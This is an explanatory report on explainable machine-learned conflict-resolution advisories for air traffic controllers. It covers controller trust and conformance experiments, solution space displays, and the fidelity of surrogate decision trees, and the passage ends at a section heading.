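# Explainable AI for machine-learned air traffic control advisories

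## What is a conflict advisory, and why is a learned one hard to understand?

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart. A conflict advisory is a suggestion from software about how to do this, such as turning one aircraft or having another climb. Some advisory programs follow rules that engineers wrote. Others learn from data, and since nobody can simply read the reasons out of a learned program, researchers have added pictures, rules and text to explain its advice. They have tested these explanations with controllers in simulators to see whether the explanations change controllers' trust, understanding, workload and willingness to follow the advice, and whether those changes are desirable.

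### The controller's problem

An en-route controller manages aircraft in cruise, between the climb out of one airport and the descent into another. Control centres divide the airspace into sectors, and a controller, often working in a pair, is responsible for every aircraft in one sector until it crosses into the next. The controller watches the traffic on a radar display and sends pilots clearances, which in cruise mostly mean a new heading or a new flight level (the altitude in hundreds of feet). *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) gives the separation rule as 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically at all times. Either is enough, so two airliners may cross directly above one another if 1,000 feet lie between them. A conflict is a prediction that two aircraft will be closer than both limits at the same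 time.

Controllers and their software predict a conflict from the closest point of approach, or CPA, the smallest distance that two aircraft will reach if both keep their current course and speed. Suppose two aircraft fly at the same level and at 480 knots, which is 8 nautical miles a minute. One is 60 miles west of a crossing point and heading east. The other is 64 miles south of it and heading north. The first will pass the crossing after 7.5 minutes and the second after 8. If **r** is the position of one relative to the other and **v** is its relative velocity, the closest approach comes at time t = −(**r**·**v**)/|**v**|², and the distance at that moment is |**r** + **v**t|. In this example, the aircraft are closest after 7 minutes and 45 seconds, when they are 2.8 miles apart. This is a conflict, and they will lose separation a little over seven minutes from now.

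The controller can tell either aircraft to turn left or right, climb or descend, or speed up or slow down, which makes twelve kinds of single manoeuvre even before choosing the size of the change. Some work much better than others. Slowing the northbound aircraft by 30 knots widens the CPA to about 5.7 miles, which is legal but leaves little margin for wind, whereas slowing the eastbound aircraft by the same amount brings both to the crossing at the same moment. Any of the twelve may also send an aircraft towards a third one, or into the next sector at a level that the neighbouring controller did not agree to.

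An advisory is one manoeuvre from this set that software proposes to the controller. The software that computes it is called a resolver. In the setting that matters most here, the controller can follow or ignore the advisory and is responsible for the outcome either way. José Manuel Cordero of CRIDA, a Madrid research centre for air traffic management, gave this responsibility as the reason trust matters. He told CORDIS, the European Commission's service for research results, that controllers are "still ultimately responsible for their decisions".

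### Two ways to learn, and what gets lost

A resolver can learn from controllers. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes this method, supervised learning, in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024). The algorithm processes a set of examples with the right answers attached, a cost function measures how far the model's output is from the expected answer, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the difference. For a resolver, an example would be the traffic picture when a controller acted, and the answer would be the clearance the controller gave. JARVIS, a project of the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the public-private partnership for modernising Europe's air traffic management, uses this approach. Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* reports that eight experienced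 en-route controllers tried advisories from a model that had learned from real controllers' decisions. For comparison, they also worked with advisories based on expert judgment, and with a conflict-detection tool alone.

Such a record contains the clearance but not the reason for it. One controller may have turned an aircraft right because of a thunderstorm, another because of an agreement with the next sector, and a third out of habit, but all three cases appear in the data as a right turn. The model can become very good at predicting right turns without containing any of these reasons.

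Reinforcement learning needs no past decisions. The program practises in a simulator and receives a positive or negative reward according to the effect of each action. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, built a version small enough to analyse in detail. It has only one aircraft and an obstacle, so there is no conflict between aircraft. The aircraft enters at the top of a square of airspace, 40 nautical miles on a side, and should leave at the middle of the bottom edge. A circular no-fly zone with a radius of 5 miles lies in the way. At every step the program can turn the aircraft 5 degrees left, turn it 5 degrees right, or hold the heading. It loses 2 points for a step away from the target, 50 for touching the edge of the square, and 200 for entering the zone. It gains 200 for arriving at the target, less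 10 for each mile of sideways error over the first few miles.

The program chooses using a neural network, which takes as input the aircraft's two coordinates, its heading, its distance to the target and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. The network outputs three numbers, one for each option. Each number is a Q-value, written Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward if the aircraft takes action a in situation s. At first the estimates are worthless and the program often acts at random. After each step, the training algorithm compares the old estimate with a new one, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward just received, max Q(s′, a′) is the highest Q-value in the new situation s′, and γ is a discount factor. It then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the two estimates. After enough flights, the program can get round the zone by taking the option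 with the highest Q-value.

Suppose the three scores at some point are 96 for left, 121 for straight on and 134 for right (invented figures in the real format), so the aircraft turns right. The scores don't show whether straight on was worse because it would have clipped the no-fly zone or because it would have ended a mile or so further from the target. Training combines every future penalty and bonus into one sum. Inspecting the network doesn't help either, because it has two layers of 128 artificial neurons with nearly 18,000 adjustable numbers, none of which stands for "no-fly zone" or "too close".

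Anyone can read the table of rewards to see what the program was trained to achieve, which is useful to an engineer. But the table is the same for every flight, so it does not explain why this aircraft should turn now, which a controller with seven minutes to act would want to know. In the crossing example, a few lines of arithmetic show why to slow the northbound aircraft and leave the other alone. A learned resolver may well propose the same thing, but it would output only the proposal and a score.

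EASA describes machine-learned models as a "black box" and contrasts them with rule-based software, which is easier to verify. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) lists opacity among the limitations of many AI agents proposed for tactical control. It presents a resolver, Mallard, that is designed to avoid this by keeping a history of the strategies it selected and the part of a plan that caused each problem. Learning is only one source of the difficulty, though, because users can struggle to follow a program even when its engineers know every line of the code. Procter and colleagues showed controllers two agents, neither described as learned, and the controllers found the one that jointly optimises the plans of many aircraft harder to interpret than the one that follows rules.

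### Explainability for whom?

EASA, the European aviation regulator, defines AI explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an application produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. Timing matters in the crossing example, where an explanation that takes eight minutes to absorb is useless.

The agency then divides explainability by audience. Operational explainability is for people who work with the system, such as pilots and controllers, who need to understand its decisions and anticipate its behaviour. EASA adds that explanations should help to build their trust. Development explainability is for engineers, certifying authorities and accident investigators, who want to trace how inputs lead to outputs, find the model's limits and detect bias in it or its data. The same material rarely serves both groups.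 EASA notes that details of a model's inner workings may be very useful to a developer but make no sense to an end user. A plot of what each of those 18,000 numbers contributes would, at best, count as development explainability.

EASA arrived at this split while preparing its first concept paper, published in December 2021, and kept it in the second issue of March 2024. It has since issued two proposals. The first, a notice of proposed amendment from November 2025, contains what EASA describes as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists explainability among the framework's key elements. The second is a new issue of the concept paper, on which EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, which the 2024 issue had deferred. According to a blog summary, *When the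 Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the new issue keeps the split between operational and development explainability. EASA's shorter statements distinguish less clearly between the two. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) uses a single heading, "transparency and explainability", for whatever users, organisations and authorities need to know about a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs.

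Researchers use "transparency" and "explainability" in incompatible ways. For Procter and colleagues, transparency is the broad term, covering both explainability (how an agent makes a decision) and interpretability (why it makes that decision). In the SESAR Joint Undertaking's description of the ARTIMATION project, explainability is the broad term, and transparency is the part of it that concerns how the model works. The MAHALO project, according to CORDIS, took transparency to mean how far the AI can explain why it made a specific decision, which is close to what Procter and colleagues call interpretability. Findings on "transparency" from these three sources therefore concern different things.

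In this report, an explanation is any information about why a resolver gave an advisory, beyond the manoeuvre itself. Transparency is how much of the reasoning behind an advisory the display shows. A black-box display shows the proposed solution without reasons, whatever kind of resolver produced it. A more transparent display puts more information on the screen, but whether this helps the controller understand more has to be tested separately.

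### Four outcomes that need not move together

Trials of these systems mostly measure four things: understanding, trust, workload and acceptance. Understanding is how well the controller grasps why the resolver proposed a particular advisory. Trust is the controller's willingness to rely on the resolver. Workload is the effort the job demands, which researchers can measure through controllers' own ratings or physiological signals. Acceptance means that the controller carries out the advisory as given. This is narrower than approval, since a controller may accept an advisory while preferring another solution, or reject one and still want to keep using the tool.

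An explanation can improve a controller's understanding of an agent while lowering their trust in it, and the controller may still accept its advice. Procter and colleagues ran sessions in which controllers watched a rule-based agent called Hawk handle a simulated sector, with a display that marked the aircraft Hawk treated as relevant to each decision. In one case, an aircraft was marked because faster traffic behind might catch up with it. The controllers saw that the difference was 12 knots, which they called "basically nothing"; at that rate the gap closes by one mile every five minutes. The display let them see what drove Hawk's behaviour, and they judged it too cautious. They based their trust on judgments like this, so a better view of the agent could lower their opinion of it. These controllers were only observing, so they did not have to accept or refuse anything. At work, a controller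 might well let a needlessly cautious clearance through because it did no harm and disputing it would take time. That controller would understand the agent well, trust it modestly and accept its advice fully, with a little extra workload from reading the display.

Explanations should therefore aim for calibrated trust, which rises when advice is good and falls when it is bad. An explanation that makes controllers trust poor advice more does harm. EASA warns that operators may over-trust or under-trust a system's outputs. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) found that controllers continuously assess how far they can rely on colleagues, institutions and tools. They would have to assess a resolver too, but they couldn't question it as they can a colleague.

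### The three projects

Much of the evidence comes from three projects that SESAR funded between 2020 and 2022.

The TAPAS project (*Towards an Automated and exPlainable ATM System*, CORDIS) sought general principles of transparency that would allow more automation in air traffic management. Its two test cases were conflict resolution and traffic flow planning. CRIDA coordinated the project, with five other participants.

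ARTIMATION looked for ways to use visualisation to make AI for conflict resolution and delay prediction understandable to its users. It ran from January 2021 to December 2022. The SESAR Joint Undertaking lists its participants as Mälardalen University in Sweden, the French civil aviation school ENAC, Sapienza University of Rome, the company Deep Blue and the air navigation organisation EUROCONTROL.

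The MAHALO project studied whether developers should build automation that solves conflicts as the controller would, called conformance, or automation that the controller can understand, and what drawbacks each choice has. TU Delft's *MAHALO* dates the project from June 2020 to December 2022. TU Delft's *MAHALO SESAR Exploratory Research project started!* lists the partners as Deep Blue, the Center for Human Performance Research, TU Delft, Linköping University and LFV, which runs Sweden's air navigation services.

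## Why did controllers reject sound advice even before machine learning?

Controllers were rejecting advisory software long before any of it learned from data. The User Request Evaluation Tool (URET), an American conflict-detection program, often gave its advice after controllers had already spotted the conflict. They used it instead to replace flight strips and amend routes, which its designers had not intended. In *Strategic Conformance*, a doctoral thesis at TU Delft, Westin (2017) attributes the poor record of such tools partly to inaccurate predictions and false alarms. Another reason was that the algorithms looked for a mathematically optimal solution, while controllers tend to settle quickly on one that works.

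EUROCONTROL tried to narrow this gap with its Controller Resolution Assistant (CORA), which offered a ranked list of solutions drawn from strategies that controllers use. Experienced controllers liked it overall in small trials, but they sometimes doubted that a suggestion would solve the conflict, and they spent a lot of time searching the list for the solution they preferred. Preferences also differed between centres, with controllers in Lisbon favouring turns and those in Malmö favouring changes of level.

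### Conformance and correctness

CORA's developers had modelled controllers as a group. Carl Westin, with Clark Borst of TU Delft and Brian Hilburn of the Center for Human Performance Research, proposed matching the software to the individual controller instead. Strategic conformance is their term for how closely the software's way of solving problems resembles that of the person using it. This includes both the solution and the reasoning behind it, but the controller sees only the solution and has to guess the reasoning. A controller who reads "turn A behind B" may assume the software chose A because A is slower, when it actually chose A to save fuel.

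An advisory can be correct without being conformal. Suppose two identical aircraft are flying towards the same point at right angles, at the same speed and level. Under international right-of-way rules, the aircraft with the other on its right should give way. Many controllers disregard this and turn one aircraft behind the other, because that leaves them little to monitor. Some prefer to turn both slightly, so that they share the detour. Turning one aircraft across the front of the other also works, but it adds miles and takes more attention. Each of these solutions is safe, and any of them could be optimal, depending on how the algorithm weighs fuel, delay and effort. But only one is conformal for a controller who always turns the eastbound aircraft behind the other.

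A conformal advisory can also be worse than the alternatives, because it reproduces the controller's habits, including bad ones. Westin acknowledges an ethical problem in that conformance can raise acceptance and trust regardless of how well the system performs, which means the trust is not calibrated.

### The MUFASA experiment

The MUFASA project (Multidimensional Framework for Advanced SESAR Automation) tested the idea without building a resolver. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) gives an early account of the experiment, and Westin's thesis describes it in full.

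Sixteen controllers from the Shannon control centre in Ireland took part. Twelve worked en-route positions, three were en-route trainees near the end of their training, and one worked in a tower. The group was fairly junior, with an average of 2.5 years of experience.

In the first session, controllers solved conflicts by hand in two-minute scenarios, which the simulator ran at four times real speed. The researchers designed four traffic situations, each with one planned conflict. They showed each in four rotations, with new names for the entry and exit points, so that controllers met the same conflict four times without noticing. All aircraft flew at the same level, so controllers could resolve conflicts only with turns and speed changes. When a controller selected an aircraft, a simplified solution space diagram appeared around it, a ring with shading on the headings that would lead to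 a conflict.

About two weeks later, the same controllers worked through the same scenarios again, this time with what the researchers called an "automation advisory". Each advisory was actually a replay of a human solution. Half replayed the controller's own earlier solution to that conflict, and half replayed a colleague's, which also worked but moved the other aircraft, used a different type of manoeuvre or went in a different direction. The advisory appeared in the diagram, and the controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject it. The researchers told controllers beforehand that every advisory would solve the conflict, though not always in the best way, and encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred. At the end, controllers reported that they had not recognised the replays.

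Each controller received 32 advisories, 512 in all, with these results:

| | Controller's own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Agreement rating (standard deviations from the mean) | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Response time when accepting | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Response time when rejecting | 6.0 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

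The overall differences in acceptance, agreement and response time were statistically significant, but traffic level mattered about as much as conformance. Controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones, and they also agreed more with the advice when they were busy. Westin suspects that time pressure led them to decide before they had fully evaluated the advisory. If so, a high acceptance rate is poor evidence that controllers found the advice good. Controllers may have responded faster to their own solutions because they understood them sooner or because they checked them less. Because every advisory in the experiment was safe, the results can't show whether controllers would also have accepted an unsafe one that resembled their own solution.

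### Rejecting one's own solution

The awkward number is the 25% that remains in the first column. Controllers rejected 64 of the 256 advisories that replayed their own solutions. (TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a web page about the follow-up project, gives 61, or 23.8%.)

The experiment could not show that controllers rejected the advice out of prejudice against machines, because they believed that all of it came from automation and there was no comparison with advice from a person. They had also been practising since the first session and may have found better solutions, as the researchers had encouraged them to do. And if a controller had solved a conflict differently in each of its four rotations, the solution counted as their "own" could have been one that they had not liked even at the time.

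Westin uses this last possibility to explain why controllers took longer to reject their colleagues' solutions than their own, even though a solution very unlike the controller's own should be the easiest to dismiss. Westin suggests that some of the rejected "own" solutions were probably a poor match for the controller's style.

The follow-up, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015), tested three possible causes of the rejections. Controllers might not solve the same conflict in the same way each time (consistency), they might distrust machines or advice from anybody (source bias), or the display might have hidden the point of the advisory (representation).

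Fourteen Swedish controllers took part, nine of them trainees just starting on-the-job training and five of them experienced approach controllers, who handle traffic near airports. The method was much as before, but with a single right-angle conflict, which each person solved by hand four times among other scenarios. The researchers used each person's usual solution across the four attempts as the conformal advisory, instead of an exact replay.

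### Does it matter who gives the advice?

To test for source bias, the five experienced controllers received the same advisories in two sessions. In one session, they heard that another air traffic controller had made the advisories, and in the other, that automation had.

The five controllers accepted 19 of the 20 advisories. The one they rejected was a conformal advisory labelled as automation, but one rejection is too little evidence to draw a conclusion from, and acceptance was too high for either the label or conformance to make a visible difference. A standard trust questionnaire also showed no difference between the sources. When the controllers compared the two directly, by marking a line with "human" at one end and "automation" at the other, they slightly favoured the human. They thought the human's solutions were safer and, above all, more like their own, although the solutions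 were identical. Two of the five controllers marked the middle of the line every time.

Two controllers also said they had accepted advisories they did not agree with. One participant explained, "I followed/agreed with all suggestions. Had no reason to distrust them." Acceptance in any of these trials may therefore overstate agreement, because a person in a simulator who knows the advice is safe has little to gain by rejecting it.

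### Does a more revealing display help?

The experiment with the nine trainees tested the effect of representation by using two versions of the solution space diagram. The simpler one was the ring from MUFASA, which shows the safe headings at the aircraft's current speed. Trainees had to scroll in steps of 10 knots to see the safe headings at other speeds. The richer version showed the whole range of speeds at once, with a shaded triangle for each conflicting aircraft. The triangle's shape hinted at that aircraft's position.

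The trainees accepted 26 of 36 advisories, and the display did not affect acceptance. They accepted 14 of the 18 conformal advisories (77.8%) and 12 of the 18 others (66.7%). This difference is in the same direction as in MUFASA, but it is well within what chance could produce. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2016), which covers this part of the study separately, also reports that conformance had no significant effect.

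The trainees found the triangles more cluttered but much better for understanding the reasoning behind an advisory, yet their acceptance of the advisories did not change. They may not have understood the advice itself any better. Westin and colleagues point out that the triangles gave a better view of the traffic but did not necessarily explain why the system suggested one solution over another. Both diagrams also contained the same information, if the trainee scrolled for it.

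The display may also have changed what the trainees wanted to do. They tended to use speed changes more often with the triangles, although three people accounted for most of the difference. Their "own" solutions came from sessions with the simpler ring, and Westin notes that these may no longer have been conformal once the trainees could see more options. A new explanation could therefore make a well-matched advisory look worse by showing the controller a better option.

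An earlier experiment also found no overall benefit. *Effects of transparency on the acceptance of automated resolution advisories* (Goritzlehner, Borst and colleagues, 2014) varied how much of the system's inner workings twelve aerospace students could see. Transparency had no main effect on acceptance, but its effect varied significantly with conflict geometry, the way the aircraft's paths meet. For instance, transparency could raise acceptance when paths cross at a sharp angle and lower it when they cross at a right angle, leaving an average effect close to zero. A trial with only one geometry, like the trainees' right-angle conflict, could not show this variation.

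The students' result is more a reason for further research than a finding about controllers, and Goritzlehner and colleagues proposed a larger experiment with professionals. Students may not solve conflicts the way controllers do. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) describes another experiment, in which undergraduates with three hours of training changed speed twice as often as heading, although working controllers rarely use speed to solve conflicts.

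### Which controller should software imitate?

The follow-up used all fourteen participants to examine consistency, and how consistent they appear depends on how finely their solutions are classified. Seven people consistently turned an aircraft to the right, for example, but only three consistently turned the same aircraft to the right. Four moved both aircraft. Westin and colleagues classified the solutions in four ways, and ten of the fourteen people did the same thing all four times under at least one of these classifications.

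One classification was based on whether the controller sent the aircraft they were moving behind the other one or in front of it. Seven people consistently chose behind, four consistently chose in front, and three did each twice. Anyone who did not split two and two counted as consistent, so about nine of the fourteen would have passed by chance if everyone had tossed a coin, compared with the eleven who did pass. Better evidence of consistency is the moderate correlation (0.49) between people's ratings of their own consistency and their behaviour. All five experienced controllers were consistent in choosing behind or in front, though they disagreed with each other about which to choose.

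Controllers' stated preferences may not match what they do. In seven people's solutions, aircraft A consistently passed behind aircraft B. In the questionnaire afterwards, nobody said they would send A behind B, and four said they would do the opposite.

Westin later analysed the manual solutions from the Irish and Swedish experiments together and found the same pattern on a larger scale. Individual controllers were consistent in their broad choices, such as whether to pass in front or behind and whether to move one aircraft or both, but not in details such as whether to turn left or right and by how many degrees. Controllers agreed with each other much less than with themselves, although most chose the same arrangement of aircraft when the conflict clearly favoured one solution.

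This makes inconsistency the most plausible of the three explanations for the rejected replays, since a replay holds fixed exactly the details that controllers vary. But Westin and colleagues say only that it could have caused the rejections. To show that it did, they would need to find that the least consistent controllers rejected their own solutions most often.

More recent studies haven't found a typical controller either. According to the 2025 survey of 16 papers, studies disagree about whether controllers mostly turn aircraft or change their level. Westin's experiments can't settle this because they didn't allow level changes. Several studies suggest that controllers become more consistent with experience. In one that compared two controllers in detail, the more consistent one accepted the other's solution only when it looked identical to their own. The other, who had less radar experience,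 sometimes adopted a colleague's solution because it seemed more efficient.

These disagreements are a practical problem for a resolver that learns from recorded clearances. Suppose half of the controllers in the data turn an aircraft 20 degrees left to solve a conflict, and the other half turn it 20 degrees right. A model trained to minimize squared error will predict a heading change of zero, which leaves the aircraft on course for the conflict. A model that picks the most common answer avoids this, but its advice will look wrong to nearly half of the controllers who receive it. Later researchers have tried training a separate model for each controller, which removes the disagreement between controllers but not the variation within one controller's choices. It would make sense to imitate only the choices that controllers repeat, such as passing behind the other aircraft, and to calculate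 the turn angle.

Even software that imitated each controller perfectly could cause trouble, because controllers work in pairs and hand over traffic to one another. If the software encourages everyone to keep their own style, the person taking over has more to work out. Westin and colleagues therefore see conformance mainly as a way to introduce a new tool. They suggest that the software start by matching the controller and gradually move towards better solutions as trust develops. One risk is that controllers would have learned to trust the tool while it agreed with them, and would need some other way to judge it once it stopped agreeing.

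## How can a resolver's reasoning be turned into pictures, rules or scores?

Researchers have tried to help controllers check advice that differs from their own solution. They have used diagrams of the manoeuvres open to an aircraft, rules that either imitate the resolver or serve as the resolver itself, and scores for how much each input affected the output.

### Shading the headings that lead to a conflict

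The solution space diagram is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose aircraft A flies east and aircraft B flies north at the same level, both at 480 knots and both 40 miles from the point where their paths cross, so that they will reach it together in five minutes. The diagram should show the controller which headings would keep A clear of B.

The calculation is easier if we treat B as stationary. A starts 40 miles west and 40 miles north of B, which puts it 56.6 miles away. A's velocity relative to B is A's velocity minus B's. This points south-east, straight at B, so the predicted CPA is zero.

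Now A turns by an angle t and keeps its speed. The relative velocity turns as well, but only by t/2. To see why, draw both velocities as arrows from one point. They are equally long, so their tips lie on a circle, and the relative velocity is the line from B's tip to A's tip. When A's tip moves round the circle by t, this line swings by half as much, because an angle at the edge of a circle is half the angle at its centre. Seen from B, A now flies along a line that starts 56.6 miles away and points t/2 to one side of B. The closest it comes is:

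CPA = 56.6 × sin(t/2) miles

A turn of 10 degrees gives a closest point of approach (CPA) of 4.9 miles, just under the legal minimum of 5. Turns of 15 and 20 degrees give 7.4 and 9.8 miles. A turn of 10.1 degrees in either direction gives exactly 5 miles. Headings run clockwise from north, so east is 090, and the forbidden band runs from about 080 to 100. The software draws a ring around A and shades that arc.

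The fuller version of the diagram adds speed, shown as distance from the centre. Each point in the disc is then a velocity that A could have, and the forbidden velocities form a wedge, the triangle on the Swedish trainees' display. The tip of the wedge is B's velocity, north at 480 knots. Its sides open 5.1 degrees either side of the south-east line and cut the 480-knot circle at headings 080 and 100. Along A's present heading, the wedge covers every speed from 402 to 573 knots. The controller can see without calculating that solving the conflict without a turn would require A to slow down by 78 knots or speed up by 93, which is more than an airliner in cruise can usually manage.

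Each additional aircraft at that level adds a wedge. Suppose a third aircraft's wedge shades the headings from 095 to 125. An advisory to turn A left to 075, across the front of B, might otherwise look odd to a controller who prefers to pass behind, but the diagram shows that the nearest open heading to the right is now 35 degrees away.

However, when the diagram shows only B, headings 075 and 105 are both open and both give 7.4 miles of separation, so the diagram can't show why a resolver chose one over the other. It also doesn't show level changes, or that the closest approach comes after 4.4 minutes if A passes behind B and after 5.8 minutes if A passes in front, so passing in front requires more monitoring.

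The drawing also goes out of date. It assumes that B holds its course and A turns instantly. If the controller waits two and a half minutes, both aircraft will be 20 miles from the crossing, and the forbidden band will reach 20.4 degrees to each side. The heading of 105, which was open when the advisory appeared, will then be inside the band.

### Showing what the software considered

A heading or route can be safe even if the software's calculations don't include it. In the TU Delft master's thesis *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control*, Berning (2021) designed displays that show the difference between the safe options and those the calculations include.

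The starting point was the travel space, which is related to the solution space diagram. It shows where the controller could place one extra waypoint between an aircraft and its exit point, rather than showing headings. Safe positions are grey, positions that would bring the aircraft within 5 miles of another are red, and a further one-mile margin is yellow. The outer edge is an ellipse because a waypoint anywhere on it adds the same distance to the flight. At 480 knots, for example, a 90-second delay limit allows 12 extra miles.

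Berning then added the workings of a route planner, which engineers had written by hand. The planner divides the airspace into square cells. It calculates which cells the aircraft could reach at fixed time intervals, trying headings a few degrees apart up to a maximum turn. It drops the cells where the aircraft would break separation, works backwards from the exit point to find complete routes, and drops those that take too long. It then picks either the shortest route or the one with the most room, depending on its settings.

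The display could show the grid and the heading limits, with blocked cells in red, late ones in blue and feasible ones in green, the best of them lightest. Pointing at a cell brought up its status or cost. The planner's map would match the travel space if the cells were tiny, but with large cells the planner might miss a good position, and only the added layers would show why.

Ten students and staff from TU Delft tested the displays. Berning chose not to use controllers, partly because they tend to be critical of automation that could take over some of their work. Participants saw five still traffic scenes, each in two versions, and answered multiple-choice questions about the planner's proposal. They had to identify its strategy, why it had not considered a certain point, and which settings would have to change to make another point feasible. They answered the same questions four times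 per scene as the display revealed more layers, starting with the green cells in one version and the grid in the other.

Correct answers and confidence both rose significantly as layers appeared. When the green cells came first, nearly everyone identified the strategy straight away. When the grid and heading limits came first, participants did better on the question about settings. People could mostly answer a question once the display contained the relevant layer, which is an encouraging but modest result. The extra layers also always came later, after participants had spent longer on the scene and tried each question at least once.

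Participants had up to seven and a half minutes per scene, while A and B meet after five. Berning did not measure how well participants understood the traffic, but observed that they concentrated on the automation and did not look at the whole situation. This is a serious problem for a controller, who may have to take over if the planner fails.

### Copying a network with a tree

A neural network has no red and green cells to draw, but engineers can train a simpler model, called a surrogate, to give the same answers. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (Hickling, Zenati and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "post hoc" for explanations of an already trained model. Explanations are intrinsic when people can read the model itself.

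TAPAS built a surrogate for its traffic-flow prototype. Flow managers, in this case, plan a day before the flights. If more aircraft plan to enter a sector in an hour than it can handle, the sector has a hotspot, and flow managers can delay some of the flights on the ground. The project trained a deep Q-network, the same type of program that steered the aircraft round the no-fly zone, to assign these delays for more than 6,500 flights a day in Spanish airspace. At each ten-minute step of a simulated day, the network gives each flight eleven Q-values, one for each extra delay from 0 to 10 minutes.

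In *Explaining deep reinforcement learning decisions in complex multiagent settings*, Kravaris, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) copied the network by training one decision tree for each of the eleven options. Each tree predicts the network's Q-value for its option from the same description of a flight that the network receives, including the flight's delay so far, the hotspots on its route and the minutes it will spend in each sector.

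The training examples came from running the trained network through 400 simulated days, with many random choices at first so that the examples would include unusual situations. Each tree starts by predicting the same number for every flight. The training algorithm then looks for a yes-or-no test, such as whether the flight's delay so far is at most 3.12 minutes, that would reduce the squared error between the tree's number and the network's. It adds the test only if a statistical check shows that the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. The method is called a stochastic gradient tree because it estimates the improvement from the slope of the error as examples arrive.

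To explain a decision, the software follows the flight down the tree for the chosen option and lists the tests on the way. These are the arguments for the delay. The tests in the tree for a different option are the arguments against. For one flight that received an extra minute, the lists were as follows, with numbers for the periods in which the software counts traffic:

| For one more minute | For no more delay |
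|---|---|
| The flight is in three hotspots | The first hotspot is in sector LECBCCC |
| The first hotspot is in period 26 | The second hotspot is in sector LECPL1W |
| The flight already has one minute of delay | The second hotspot is in period 25 |
| The third hotspot is in period 26 | The third hotspot is in period 26 |
| The flight spends 19 minutes in its first sector | The flight already has one minute of delay |

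Two of the five facts appear on both sides. Kravaris and colleagues therefore compare the lists and treat the differences as the reason for the decision. That helps, but a list contains only the tests that the flight met on its way down the tree and doesn't show whether changing one of those facts would have changed the outcome. For example, a flow manager who reads that the flight is in three hotspots can't tell whether it would have avoided the delay if it were in only two.

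The lists can also be numerous and long. One flight, IBE3340, built up 100 minutes of delay through 23 additions, each with its own list. The trees were up to 28 levels deep when trained on a single day's traffic and up to 35 when trained on several days in succession, so some lists could be much longer than these.

In *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, Valle, Lema and colleagues report that flow managers who tried the prototype over three days in Madrid found the explanations appropriate but didn't need the step-by-step detail for live work. The managers thought the detail would probably be useful for training and certification. They consulted it more when a solution was complicated, for instance when a flight with no hotspot on its original route was delayed because other delays had created a new hotspot. They also said they already trust a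 black box, EUROCONTROL's slot allocation program, because it solves the problem.

These users were flow managers, who had hours to study a plan. TAPAS's prototype for controllers showed a table of conflicts and proposed actions instead of a surrogate tree.

### How good is the copy?

A surrogate explains the network only to the extent that the two behave alike. Researchers measure this as fidelity, the share of tested situations in which both choose the same action. Kravaris and colleagues call the fidelity of their trees "remarkable".

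Guo, Zhou and Wei (2022), in *Exploring online and offline explainability in deep reinforcement learning for aircraft separation*, give figures for a task closer to conflict resolution. Their networks keep aircraft apart on crossing routes by telling each one to speed up, slow down or hold its speed. They copied two networks in two simulated airspaces with trees of different depths. Choosing at random would give a fidelity of 33%, and their trees with normalised inputs did better:

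| Network and airspace | One layer | Three layers | Six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network, airspace A | 46.6% | 90.8% | 95.8% |
| First network, airspace B | 88.9% | 94.7% | 97.7% |
| Second network, airspace A | 68.5% | 78.6% | 78.2% |
| Second network, airspace B | 57.5% | 79.0% | 88.2% |

In airspace A, even the best tree for the second network output a different action from the network more than one time in five. An operator reading that tree would sometimes see reasons for an action the network had not chosen.

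A high fidelity score can also be misleading. A one-layer tree has only two end points, so it can recommend at most two of the three actions, yet one such tree matched the network 88.9% of the time. Most decisions in that airspace must have been fairly repetitive, and a tree can score well by getting those right while missing the rare, difficult ones. The measure also treats all disagreements equally. In the flow prototype, a tree that chooses 2 minutes when the network chooses 1 counts as just as wrong as a tree that chooses 10. Even when the tree and the network recommend the same action, they may do so for different reasons.

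Letting the tree make the decisions creates a further problem. *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling* (2024), which concerns computer job scheduling, found that a small error could lead the tree to pick a different job from the network, taking it into situations that were not in its training data, where it behaved unpredictably. The remedy was to retrain the tree repeatedly with an algorithm called DAgger, which adds the situations the tree reaches to its training data, along with the network's decisions in them. A tree used only for explanation avoids this drift because the network still makes the decisions, but new traffic can still be unlike anything in the training data.

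Even a small tree may need simplifying before anyone can use it. Guo and colleagues used soft decision trees, in which each branching point weighs all the inputs together instead of testing one. In their example, the inputs are seven features for each of six aircraft. The operator's display highlights only the most heavily weighted feature at each branching point. For one aircraft that slowed down near an intersection, these were its distance from its destination, another aircraft's distance from its own destination, and the distance to the nearest aircraft. A controller would accept the last of these at once, but the second is harder to make sense of. Guo and colleagues take it as a sign that the tree uses information about more than the closest traffic, but it could just as well be a quirk of the tree that the resolver it copies doesn't share.

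### Rules that are the resolver

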